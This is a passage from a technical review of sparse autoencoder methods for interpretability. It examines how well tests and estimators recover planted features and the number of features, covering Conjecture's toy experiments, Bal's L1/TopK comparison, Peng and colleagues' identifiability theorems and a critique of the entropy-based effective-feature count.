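Chanin also deliberately separated when a latent fires from its direction, by shuffling the decoder's directions among the latents of a published autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. On two benchmarks that train classifiers on the latents, accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.858 to 0.857 on one and staying at 0.881 on the other.

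The same shuffle would leave MMCS, MCC, recovery and uniqueness unchanged, because the dictionary still contains the same directions. A useless dictionary could therefore pass separate tests of direction and firing. F1 can detect the shuffle if the researcher matches each latent to a feature by direction and then checks that same latent's firing. If the researcher matches them by firing, F1 doesn't change either.

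### L1 and TopK on 22 represented features

Bal scored dictionaries on the toy network that represents 22 of its 32 features in eight dimensions. Each dictionary had 128 latents, and Bal ran each setting with three random seeds. The last column shows the share of the 22 represented features that at least one latent matched with an unsigned cosine of 0.90 or more. Bal calls this "recovery precision", but it is a recall, because surplus latents do not reduce it.

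| Method | Setting | Active count | Reconstruction loss | Recovery at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.00309 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| L1 | λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.00334 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.00515 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.01427 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.00031 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.00060 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.00166 | 0.53 ± 0.13 |
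| TopK | k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.01064 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

With about four active latents, TopK recovered every represented feature in all three runs, and L1 recovered about three-quarters. For both methods, the settings that reconstructed the activations best recovered the fewest features. As k rose from 4 to 13, TopK's reconstruction loss fell by a factor of 34, while recovery fell from 1.00 to 0.11.

In eight dimensions, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding any features. Sixteen latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, can rebuild any activation exactly with at most eight active. This solution is possible when up to k = 13 latents can be active, but not when k = 4. The recovery rate at k = 13 is 11 per cent, the same as expected from 128 random directions. Conjecture had already seen low reconstruction loss with poor recovery when the L1 penalty was too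 weak, and high explained variance can also accompany poor recovery in much larger tests.

The exact recovery rates are less certain than the spread across the three seeds indicates. When Bal retrained the k = 4 and k = 13 dictionaries with fully deterministic code, k = 4 again recovered all 22 features, but k = 13 recovered 18 instead of two or three. That change is much larger than the standard deviation of six percentage points in the original k = 13 runs. Bal attributes it to the new code converging to different weights. The smaller k did better both times, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

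Latents can also fire incorrectly when recovery is perfect. The k = 4 dictionary has four active latents per input, but an average input contains only 1.1 represented features. If each active feature accounts for one firing, nearly three in four firings are false. A recovery rate of 1.00 also doesn't limit the count much, because it doesn't restrict how many of the 128 latents are surplus.

Bal also measured how much the L1 penalty reduces latent values. For 5,000 new activations, Bal kept each dictionary's choice of active latents and refitted only their values. With about four active latents, the L1 values rose by 22.5 per cent on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91 per cent. Refitting TopK reduced its error by 65 per cent but left the average value almost unchanged, so TopK had no general bias towards low values. Neither the direction scores nor F1 would detect the L1 bias,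 because cosines are unaffected by length and F1 depends only on whether a latent is above zero.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

Bal next tested whether the latent closest to a feature affects the toy network's output. The ablation test takes inputs with only that feature active, encodes them, and sets the matched latent to zero. It then decodes the result and passes it through the toy network's output layer. If the latent carries the feature, the feature's output should fall and the other outputs should barely change. Bal divides the fall by the average change in the other outputs. The steering test starts from inputs without the feature, switches the latent on, and measures how much the feature's output rises.

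In the original k = 4 dictionary, the median ablation ratio was 169, so removing a latent usually affected its own feature far more than the others. In the k = 13 dictionary, the median was zero because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature in 500 samples, so setting them to zero had no effect. Two of the 22 matched latents in the k = 4 dictionary also never fired for their feature.

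The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 17 silent latents for k = 13 as matches that passed the 0.90 threshold. Only two or three features passed it in that dictionary, and Bal identifies just one silent match among them, with a cosine of 0.92. The other silent latents were only the closest of 128 poor candidates, so their silence is unsurprising. In the deterministic rerun, 18 features passed, and three of them had silent latents.

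The two silent matches in the k = 4 dictionary are more informative, since their cosines were above 0.9999. The rerun also produced two silent matches, and Bal traced both to antipodal pairs in the toy network. The second and ninth features form one of these pairs, and a single latent pointing along the second feature was the closest match for both. This latent fires when the second feature is active, but when the ninth is active, the encoder's input to the latent is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The cosine between the latent and the ninth feature is −0.9997, which counts as a nearly perfect recovery once the sign is removed.

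So the latent fired on every sample of the second feature and on none of the ninth. Steering still worked for the ninth feature, because forcing the latent to a negative value raised that feature's output strongly and specifically. The latent's direction is therefore correct for the ninth feature, but the encoder never uses it for that feature. (A latent can also stay silent through feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in its place.)

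Bal concludes that the dictionary learned one latent for the whole axis, and that better training would not remove the problem. The test does not fully establish this, because it checks only the latent with the highest unsigned cosine. Another latent could point in the ninth feature's direction with a slightly lower cosine and fire correctly, and matching by signed cosine would find it.

Suppose two planted features have opposite directions and a dictionary has a single latent along one of them. With unsigned cosines, MMCS, MCC, recovery and uniqueness are all perfect, even though the dictionary has one latent for two features. F1 averaged over latents can also be nearly perfect, because the one latent does detect its own feature. In a network made up entirely of such pairs, counting live latents would give one feature per dimension instead of two, which would indicate no superposition.

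### A small check on GPT-2

Bal applied the same procedure to a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. GPT-2 small has no planted directions, so Bal wrote eight prompts about each concept and eight that were not, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Because this direction is approximate, Bal lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5, which allows angles of up to 60 degrees. Seven concepts passed, but for one of the seven, the matched latent never fired.

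One in seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. The silent latent could also be a poor match for the concept, since the concept's direction is an estimate and the threshold is loose. The same latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, which could mean the dictionary lacks separate latents for them or the estimated directions share an error. Bal leaves this open. The check shows researchers can look for silent matches in a real model, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how common they are.

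### What a test of a count needs

A count of live latents can be wrong because some features have no latent and because some latents are surplus:

live latents = planted features − missed features + surplus latents

For the dictionary in the worked example, this is 4 = 3 − 1 + 2. For the dictionary with the merged latent, it is 3 = 3 − 2 + 2, where the two missed features and two surplus latents cancel. A test therefore has to report missed features and surplus latents separately.

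Scoring a learned dictionary against the planted features requires matching features and latents one to one by signed cosine, with a threshold well above what random directions would reach. Bal deliberately lets several features share a latent, because one-to-one matching could hide such collisions. That helps diagnose a dictionary, but it counts one latent as two recovered features. When counting recovered features, the second should be treated as missed unless it has its own latent.

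The test should then measure each matched latent's precision and recall in detecting its feature, and average F1 over all the planted features, counting unmatched features as zero. Averaging over latents instead would leave out the missed features. Latents that fire but have no match make up the surplus.

The test has to check both a latent's direction and when it fires. If two planted features always fire together, a single latent that merges them fires at exactly the right times for both, and only its direction shows that it is a mixture. A latent with the right direction that never fires adds nothing to effective features, F, so a test based on directions alone would score a feature as recovered even though the estimator cannot count it.

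## Can the planted number of features be found without being told it?

The scores in the previous section require the list of planted features, and nobody has such a list for a real network. In their 2022 experiments at Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge planted a known number of features, trained autoencoders of many widths, and looked for signs of the right width that a researcher could see without the list.

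### 512 features in 256 dimensions

They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, or two features per dimension. On average, five features fired on each input, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

They set the firing probabilities in three steps. First they drew 512 numbers from a bell curve with random correlations between the entries, and replaced each number with its percentile. Then they multiplied the percentiles by a factor that shrank exponentially down the list, so that later features fired less often. Finally they rescaled the results to give an active count of five.

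A reader commented that the correlations, which should have made some features fire together, apply only to the firing probabilities. Given those probabilities, each feature fires independently of the others, and this was accepted in the reply. Some features therefore fired together more often than chance if the probabilities were drawn separately for each input, but none did if they were drawn once for the whole dataset. Conjecture tried no other levels of correlation, so the experiment is weak evidence about correlated features.

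### Recovery across penalties and widths

Training minimised

(1/N) ‖a − â‖² + (α/D) Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where N is the number of dimensions, D is the number of latents and α sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Conjecture scored recovery by MMCS, the average cosine between each planted feature and its closest latent.

The autoencoders recovered the features when D was set to the correct value of 512 and α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With α fixed at 0.1, recovery stayed high for dictionaries up to eight times the correct size, though MMCS fell slowly as the dictionary grew.

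Larger dictionaries appeared to need a larger α. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the post, saw no reason why useless extra latents should change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, and correctly suspected a scaling factor in the loss. Multiplying the loss by N gives the standard form, with λ = αN/D. At α = 0.1, λ is 0.05 for 512 latents but only 0.006 for 4,096, which is below the range that worked at 512. The larger dictionaries therefore trained under a much weaker penalty, which may explain their slightly lower MMCS. A 2023 replication, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, dropped the division by D and found that one penalty then suited a broad range of widths.

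### Dead latents

A dead latent is one that no longer fires on any input. If every planted feature already has a latent, an extra latent can only duplicate or mix what the others represent. The penalty discourages this redundant activity, so training tends to push the less accurate copy towards zero. Once the latent is zero on every input, the ReLU passes no gradient back to it and it stays dead. When a dictionary has too few latents, all of them are useful. Dead latents should therefore start to appear when the width exceeds the number of features.

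Conjecture counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero for 500 training batches, or 128,000 inputs. Dead latents almost never appeared in dictionaries of up to 512 latents, but they did appear in larger dictionaries and under stronger penalties. Among the runs with no dead latents, the one with the largest dictionary and penalty had D = 512 and α = 0.177, which is within the range where recovery was best.

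Too high a penalty also kills latents in a dictionary of the right width, so a researcher has to vary both the penalty and the width to interpret dead latents. Conjecture's plot stopped counting at 100 dead latents, so it shows roughly where latents begin to die but not how many survive in a large dictionary. The number of survivors would be a more direct estimate of the number of features.

### A flat stretch in the loss

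Suppose a single latent with value z represents a feature of strength s, and training minimises (s − z)² + λz, where λ is the sparsity penalty. The minimum is at z = s − λ/2, so a stronger penalty lowers the latent's value, but the latent keeps firing until λ reaches 2s. If every feature has its own latent, the dictionary can therefore keep the same solution over a range of penalties, apart from this shrinkage. Beyond that range, latents switch off and the reconstruction collapses. If there are too few latents, any extra sparsity damages the reconstruction, so Conjecture expected no such range.

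In the toy data with 512 latents, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant as the penalty coefficient rose, then jumped. The penalty term also had a flat stretch before it fell to zero. MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped.

To find the width as well, Conjecture took the logarithm of each of the two losses, standardised the results and added them. The sum clearly showed when the penalty was too strong but made the right width harder to identify. After a reader criticised the combined plot, the authors agreed that looking at each loss separately would be better. They marked the method as deprecated in their 2023 slides.

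### Agreement with larger dictionaries

Conjecture's last sign assumes that there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one. They matched each latent in a dictionary to the closest latent in a larger dictionary trained from a different random start, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. With 512 planted features, they expected four cases.

- If both dictionaries have 512 latents, both learn the planted features and agreement is close to 1.
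- If the smaller one has fewer than 512, it learns mixtures that the larger one lacks, and agreement is lower.
- If the smaller one has 512 and the larger one has more, the larger one's surplus latents don't enter the average, and agreement stays close to 1.
- If both have more than 512, the smaller one's surplus latents have no good match, and agreement falls.

Agreement can fall a lot in the last case. Suppose a dictionary has 1,024 latents, half of which match planted features while the other half are dead and point in random directions. In 256 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the closest of 2,048 latents. Agreement with a 2,048-latent dictionary would therefore be about 0.6.

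Agreement peaked at the true width in the toy data. In June 2023, Logan Riggs and a collaborator published *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which shows their own plots of recovery, dead latents and agreement beside the originals. They also released their code, because Conjecture's was proprietary.

The second case is the weak point because, as Conjecture noted, an undersized dictionary might instead learn only the most common planted features. Each of its latents would then have a match in the larger dictionary, so agreement would be high well below the true width. A peak at 512 therefore depends on small dictionaries learning mixtures, which they might not do if some features are much more common than others.

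### Whether two features per dimension is too easy

Several readers thought two features per dimension made the test too easy. One argued that at this ratio the features would mostly form antipodal pairs, which interfere with each other less than the crowded arrangements expected in a real network. The reader then withdrew part of the objection, because Conjecture's directions are random and random directions do not form such pairs. The objection still applies to a toy network that learns its own directions.

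For random directions, the number of features per dimension is not what determines the interference on a given input. The total overlap of the active features with any other direction has a typical size of

√(L0 × E[c²] / N)

where L0 is the active count, E[c²] is the average squared strength of an active feature and N is the number of dimensions. For Conjecture's data this is √(5 × ⅓ / 256), or about 0.08, against an average feature strength of 0.5. The number of planted features does not appear in the formula. More features do give the encoder more candidates to confuse, but the low interference comes mainly from having only five active features in 256 dimensions.

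In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised the ratio to eight in *Minor sparse coding update* by planting 512 features in 64 dimensions. They also made the firing rates fall as a power law instead of exponentially. If five features still fired at a time, the typical interference doubled to 0.16. Eight features per dimension is well below the 21 in SynthSAEBench's standard configuration.

### The same signs in a small language model

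Conjecture then looked for the three signs in a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The autoencoders took a hidden layer of 1,024 numbers as input, and the largest autoencoder had 102,400 latents. In the layer Conjecture treated as representative, the results did not resemble those from the toy data.

| Sign | Toy data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appear above 512 latents | None, even at 102,400 |
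| Combined loss | Peaks at suitable penalties | No obvious peaks |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | Peaks at 512 | Never above about 0.4 |

Tristan Hume, who was doing similar work at Anthropic, reported the same contrast in a comment. His team saw clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but had found none on real data.

If dead latents appear only when an autoencoder has more latents than the layer has features, finding none at 102,400 latents implies that the layer has more than 102,400 features. Conjecture drew this conclusion very tentatively and estimated over 400 features per dimension. That estimate uses the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Dividing by the 1,024 dimensions of the layer the autoencoders were trained on gives over 100.

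The other signs did not support this reading. Agreement between the dictionaries was below 0.4, so they had mostly not learned the same features, and there could have been no dead latents because training had not yet eliminated the surplus latents. Conjecture listed other possible causes, including background noise and features without one consistent direction. A co-author later wrote that the autoencoders were probably undertrained, and regretted publishing a specific figure because many people had read too much into it.

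The 2023 update used a much smaller language model, with 64 numbers in its hidden layer. The post accompanying the slides reports that the toy and language-model plots now looked much more alike. It very tentatively puts the number of features between 512 and 1,024, or 8 to 16 per dimension, and reports that roughly 600 of them were easy to label. However, Sharkey and colleagues listed 31 latents as a random sample and marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things, and a latent that does so cannot count as one feature.

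### Average agreement and the number of stable latents

*Small Transformers*, the replication that corrected the penalty, also helps explain the low agreement. It used a hidden layer of 128 numbers and looked at each latent's cosine with its closest match in larger dictionaries, instead of only the average. Some latents had nearly identical matches, while the rest had cosines of about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give.

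In a dictionary of 512 latents, most had a nearly identical partner. In one of 2,048, most had none and many were never active, but the total number with close partners was higher. Average agreement therefore fell while the number of stable latents was still rising, so a researcher who chose the width with the highest average would stop too early. The number of latents that recur at larger widths is a better guide, but it gives a count of features only if it stops growing.

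Agreement also depends on how long the autoencoders train. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, up to 0.73. In a larger language model, agreement at first appeared to depend on whether the dictionary's width exceeded some threshold, but with enough training, all the widths tested reached similar agreement relative to chance. A peak in agreement can therefore reflect the training time rather than the number of features. Restarting dead latents, a common remedy, also briefly raised agreement to 0.888.

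### Adding and pruning latents

Researchers in signal processing worked on the problem of unknown width before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, adjusts the width during training. For each input, the underlying algorithm picks the dictionary directions that overlap with it most and subtracts their best fit. It then updates the directions using averages of what is left over.

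This algorithm can fail even when it has the right width. Schnass planted 48 features in 32 dimensions, with two active per input, and gave the algorithm both the width and the active count. In ten runs from random starts, it found 46 features in four runs and 44 in the other six. The missing features always came in pairs. For each pair, one latent pointed midway between the two features, and two latents pointed to some other feature. The dictionary f₁, f₁, (f₂ + f₃)/√2 from the worked example in the previous section has the same pattern. Schnass sketches a proof that such a solution is stable, so further training would not correct it.

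The reconstruction errors show which direction is missing. If f₂ and f₃ are at right angles and an input contains only f₂, the merged latent's best reconstruction is (f₂ + f₃)/2, which leaves an error of (f₂ − f₃)/2. An input containing only f₃ leaves the opposite error. Both errors lie on the same line, and a latent along that line can be combined with the merged one to represent both features. Schnass uses the errors to construct a replacement for one of the duplicates. With these replacements, the algorithm recovered the full dictionary in all the synthetic tests.

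Schnass avoids the need for a given width by splitting replacement into two steps, removing latents that are unused or nearly identical to others and adding promising candidates. As it runs, the algorithm also slowly raises the number of latents it may use per input. In several experiments on synthetic data with noise, the algorithm recovered the planted dictionary from starting dictionaries of various sizes.

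This is the clearest positive answer from planted data, but the data were favourable. In Schnass's model, a random permutation assigns the strengths to the features on each input, so all features are equally common and no two tend to fire together. Removing only the unused latents is harder when some real features rarely fire.

### Choosing the shortest description

Another approach treats the dictionary as a way of compressing the data. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL Framework for Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning*, choose the model with the shortest total description in bits. The total covers the dictionary, the active latents with their values, and the remaining error. A larger dictionary takes more bits to describe but can shorten the description of each input, so the total has a minimum at some width without the researcher having to tune a penalty.

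For example, suppose storing one direction in 256 dimensions takes 8 bits per number, or 2,048 bits, and having the latent saves 10 bits each time its feature fires. The latent is worth including if the feature fires at least 205 times in the dataset. The width chosen this way therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the number of features. On a small sample, the shortest description leaves out rare features even if they are real.

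### When the activations determine the number of features

All these methods assume that the activations contain enough information to determine the number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this is true under certain conditions. They describe a dictionary by its size m, the number of directions in it, and its description length k, the largest number of directions it uses on any one input. (Description length here is measured in active latents, not bits.) The planted dictionary has size M and description length K.

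The directions have length 1, the strengths are never negative, and the directions B must satisfy

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1 and every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. The limit is 2k because the difference between two lists of strengths with k active entries each has at most 2k non-zero entries. The condition ensures that this difference never maps to zero, so two different lists never produce the same activation. Random directions satisfy it with high probability if there are enough dimensions.

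The data must also be rich. Every set of K features has to occur together on some inputs, at strengths varied enough that a finite number of lower-dimensional slices could not contain them all. The theorem then states that a dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must be the planted one, apart from the order of its directions, if it meets any of these conditions:

- it has the same size and description length as the planted dictionary
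- it has a shorter description length, whatever its size
- it is smaller and has less than twice the description length.

Earlier work established uniqueness in the first case. The planted dictionary cannot meet the second or third condition, so no dictionary that meets them can reproduce the activations exactly. K is therefore the shortest description length that works at any size, and M is the smallest size that works at that length. In principle, a researcher could find both numbers from the activations alone.

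The hardest part of the proof is to show that a dictionary with k < 2K needs at least M directions. Peng and colleagues link each planted direction to the competing directions that rebuild it, and show that any group of planted directions is linked to at least as many competing ones. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, each planted direction can then be matched to a different competing direction, so m, the number of competing directions, is at least M. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide checks in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

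The pentagon illustrates the trade-off between the two numbers. If each input contains one of the five features, five directions can describe every input with one active at a time. Three directions 120 degrees apart can also rebuild any point in the plane, but they need two active at once, which is twice the description length. (The three directions do not meet the condition on B, so they are an illustration and not a case of the theorem.)

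### Where the assumptions fail

Many toy networks violate the condition on directions because they store features in antipodal pairs, which cancel when both features are equally active. The theorem therefore does not apply to these networks, including Bal's network with 22 features.

Conjecture's random directions fit the theorem better, but the richness assumption is still hard to meet. There are about 290 billion ways to choose five features from 512, and each set would have to occur at many different strengths, so a training sample cannot contain them all. K also has to be at least the largest number of features active in any one input. If features fire independently and five are active on average, roughly one input in a hundred has more than ten.

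The theorem also requires exact reconstruction and does not provide a way to find the dictionary. A trained autoencoder always leaves some error, and a researcher cannot tell from the error alone whether a slightly larger dictionary would remove it.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, for dictionaries that have fewer than M latents and only approximate the activations. It assumes that exactly K features fire on every input, that no feature always accompanies another, and that the strengths are not distributed too unevenly. The dictionary must use the correct K and have a reconstruction loss within a constant factor of the best possible at its size.

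Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i fires, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. The dictionary is then certain to recover feature i, in both direction and firing, if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Small dictionaries therefore learn the most common features, and larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. If the probabilities fall as 1/i², the guaranteed number grows as the square root of m, so quadrupling the width only doubles it. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more than the guaranteed number.

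This result assumes that the researcher knows K, so it replaces one unknown with another, though in the simulations it tolerates some error in K. The result also strengthens the objection to using agreement as a sign of width, because latents for the most common features will have matches in every larger dictionary.

Peng and colleagues looked for such matches in autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large models that turn texts into vectors. They required a cosine of at least 0.7, whereas random directions in these spaces would reach less than 0.1. At a width of 4,096, about 70 per cent of the latents had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Latents that fired more often were more likely to have matches, as the theory predicts. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal components,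 the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15 per cent.

These matches are good evidence that many latents do not depend on the choice of width or dataset. But they don't provide an estimate of M, because the theory predicts a stable set of common features whether M is just above 131,072 or many times larger.

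## Does the entropy-based count of effective features follow the known answer?

Researchers who look for the right dictionary width must decide how to treat latents that hardly ever fire. Bereska and colleagues avoid this decision by weighting each latent by how much it is used, so a surplus latent that rarely fires adds almost nothing to the count, whatever the width. They tested this count, the effective features F, on toy networks whose weights show how many features each network kept.

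### From latents to a number

They train an SAE on a layer's activations, run it on many inputs and add up each latent's values. Dividing this sum by the total for all latents gives the latent's share of the activation:

pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|

where zᵢₛ is the value of latent i on input s. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and F = exp(H). Dividing F by the number of dimensions N gives the effective features per dimension.

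F measures how hard it is to guess which latent a randomly chosen unit of activation came from. It equals the number of equally likely latents that would make the guess just as hard. Ecologists use the same formula to turn the abundances of species into an effective number of species. Jost (2006) explains in *Entropy and diversity* why they take the exponential. When a community grows from eight equally common species to sixteen, its entropy in bits rises only from 3 to 4, but the exponential of the entropy doubles.

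It is safer to read F as a measure of how many latents account for most of the activation than as the smallest number of neurons that avoids interference. Bereska and colleagues cite Shannon's source coding theorem to support the second reading, but the theorem concerns messages sent one symbol at a time, whereas a layer can carry several features at once, each with its own strength. Twenty features that can occur in any combination need twenty directions at right angles to avoid interference, however rare some of them are, but F is below twenty if their shares are unequal.

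The shares also depend on how the SAE is built. If the encoder and decoder weights are unconstrained, halving a latent's values and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the latent's share. Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which removes most of the freedom to rescale latents this way.

The L1 penalty affects the shares too. The paper's appendix gives an active latent's value as r/λ, where r is the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained, projected onto this latent's direction. But for a direction of length 1, the penalty subtracts λ/2, as in the single-latent example of the previous section:

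z = r − λ/2

Subtracting λ/2 changes the shares, unlike dividing every value by λ, because it removes a larger fraction of small values. The validation used λ = 0.1, so each active latent loses 0.05. Suppose a feature's strength is uniform between 0 and 1. Its latent loses about 10 per cent of its total activation if the feature's vector has length 1, and about 44 per cent if the length is 0.2. A feature that the network represents weakly therefore counts for less in F than its true activity would justify.

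### Cases with known shares

We can check the formula without an autoencoder by choosing the shares directly. The table shows this check for a layer with five dimensions. The last column uses the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², which applies the measure from the section on toy networks to activation shares.

| Latents | Live latents | F | F/N | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with equal shares | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
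| 20 with shares falling as 0.7^i | 20 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 20 equal, each split into two equal copies | 40 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| 20 falling as 0.7^i, each split into two equal copies | 40 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| 20 equal, plus one as active as all the others together | 21 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

F equals the number of latents when they all have equal shares. If the dictionary is correct and the features are equally active, F also equals the number of features, and this is the only case in which we can expect the two to agree in a test.

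In the second row, F is 7.6 even though the dictionary has one correct latent for each of the 20 features. The most active feature has 30 per cent of the activation, and the least active has about 0.03 per cent. A test that required F to be 20 would wrongly reject a perfect dictionary. The experimenter should instead compare the estimate with 7.6, the value the formula gives when applied to the true activity of the planted features.

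The result depends heavily on the choice of formula. Jost describes a family of effective numbers with an order q. Order 0 counts every type equally, order 1 is exp(H), and order 2 is the participation ratio. All orders give the same number when the shares are equal, but higher orders give less weight to rare types. Jost prefers order 1 because it weights each type by its frequency, without favouring rare or common ones. That is a good reason to use order 1 to describe a community, but 7.6 is still not the number of species in it.

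The gap can be large in practice. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues report that 21,000 latents fired while F was 5,600. (Elsewhere the paper puts the same layer at about 10,000.)

Shi and colleagues define packing degree as the number of features per dimension that a decoder of a stated type can read back to within a stated error. The error is relative to each feature's own variance, so a faint or rare feature counts as much as any other if the decoder can read it. If a decoder could read all 20 unequal features, the packing degree would be 4, compared with 1.5 for F/N.

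### Duplicates and dominant features

Splitting every latent into two equal copies halves each share, which adds ln 2 to the entropy and so doubles F. This happens whether the copies fire together at half strength or take turns firing at full strength. Jost calls this the doubling property and credits it to Hill, who introduced it in 1973. An ecologist who counted males and females as separate species would likewise expect the number of species to double.

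*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* states a related rule, the replication principle. Pooling two collections with the same distribution doubles the effective number if they have no types in common. Two copies of a latent represent the same feature, so they don't meet this condition. But the formula uses only each latent's total activation, so it can't distinguish two copies of one feature from two different features with the same totals.

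In the fourth row, splitting all the unequal features gives F = 15.2, which is closer to the planted number of 20 than the perfect dictionary's 7.6. A researcher who used the planted number as the reference would be misled into preferring the dictionary with duplicates.

Splitting only some latents has a smaller effect. If the split latents together hold a share q of the activation, F is multiplied by 2^q. Splitting the most active of the 20 unequal latents raises F from 7.6 to 9.4, while splitting the least active leaves it at 7.6. F is therefore robust to duplicates of rare features but not of common ones.

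The last row adds a feature that is much more active than the rest. The appendix lists as a property of entropy that adding a feature always raises the count. This is true if all the features have equal shares, but not in general. Adding a feature as active as the other 20 combined lowers F from 20 to 8.9. In this example, a new feature lowers F once it is about three times as active as each existing one. If a network learned such a feature, F would show less superposition even though the network still represented everything it had before.

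### The test on 100 toy networks

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks, each with 20 input features and five dimensions. Importance fell with the feature index i as 0.7^i, and sparsity S ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the networks. They collected 10,000 activation vectors from each network and trained an SAE on them, with 40 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

The input features are all equally active, so the correct value of F would be 20 if the network represented all 20 with vectors of equal length. The importances fall as 0.7^i, but they affect only the toy network's loss, so F should not be computed from them directly, which would give 7.6. Importance changes F indirectly, by determining which features the network drops and how long the other vectors are. The correct F therefore runs from about 5 on dense data to 20 on sparse data, or from 1 to 4 per dimension.

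They first applied the formula to the toy networks' weights and report a correlation of 0.99 ± 0.01. They then applied it to the SAEs' activations and report 0.94 ± 0.02. The Frobenius measure, the sum of squared weights divided by N, also reached 0.99 on the toy weights. It failed on the SAE weights, where its values fell between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4 and were not linearly related to the expected values. They blame the L1 penalty, which changes the size of the weights.

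That failure shows the SAE's weights are a poor basis for a count, but it doesn't show that entropy is the best way to summarise the activations. A fair comparison would apply other formulas to the same activations, such as a count of live latents or the participation ratio. The appendix describes both as members of Hill's family but gives no results for them.

The low values also mean that either the SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly or the divisor was no longer five. With a divisor of five, the squared lengths of all 40 latents would add up to between 0.5 and 3.5, but an SAE with shared encoder and decoder weights needs a total of at least 5 to fully reconstruct activations in five dimensions. The validation reports neither the reconstruction error nor how closely the latents matched the planted directions.

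### What the correlations compare

For the result on the weights, the paper correlates F or the Frobenius measure with what it describes only as the observable patterns in the interference matrix. It doesn't explain how it reduces this 20 × 20 matrix to the single number per network that a correlation needs. The appendix gives the settings for the later experiments but not for this one.

The result on the activations is compared with reference values from the toy weights. If the entropy formula produced those values, the correlation of 0.94 means that the SAE roughly preserves the formula's answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because any error in the formula would affect both sets of values. If the Frobenius measure produced them, they carry its bias of overcounting features with long vectors. The number of vectors above a fixed length would have been a more independent reference.

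The high correlation on the weights is also easier to achieve than it looks. When k features have vectors of length 1 and the others have length 0, F and the sum of squared weights both equal k, so both measures give k/N features per dimension. They disagree mainly when vectors have intermediate lengths or lengths above 1, so almost any two sensible measures will correlate highly across a set of networks with few such vectors.

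### Why a high correlation is not enough

Multiplying all the estimates by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change their correlation with the correct counts. Suppose an estimator returned 10 plus a tenth of the correct count. It would give 10.5 for a network that represents five features and 12 for one with 20. It would correlate perfectly with the correct count, but it would give more than two features per dimension for every network, including those with no superposition. To check the scale, Bereska and colleagues would need to report the average error, or the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

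Even with the best linear correction, a correlation of 0.94 leaves 12 per cent of the variance unexplained. If the correct counts were spread evenly from 5 to 20, the typical remaining error would be about 1.5 features. That is small compared with the full range but large enough to make two similar networks hard to compare.

Another problem is that the main experiment varied only sparsity and kept the number of planted features at 20. As S rises, the network represents more features, but many other properties of the activations change too. For example, the average length of the activation vector falls, so it would correlate negatively with the number of represented features even though it doesn't measure them. An estimator could therefore score well by responding to sparsity instead of the number of features.

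Separating the two would require changing the number of features while keeping sparsity fixed. Two tests missing from the validation could do this. The first is to plant 10, 20 and 40 equally active features at the same S and check whether F doubles each time. The second is to vary weight decay, which Liu and colleagues used to change how many features a toy network represents without changing its data.

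Very sparse networks also pose a sampling problem. At S = 0.999, each feature fires in about 10 of the 10,000 samples, and about 98 per cent of the samples contain no active feature. The features' total activations then differ by chance even if their true rates are equal. For 20 equally represented features with uniform strengths, this chance variation alone lowers F from 20 to about 19, so the SAE doesn't cause the whole gap. A larger problem is that the SAE has only about 200 samples with an active feature from which to learn 20 directions.

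### Comparison or literal count

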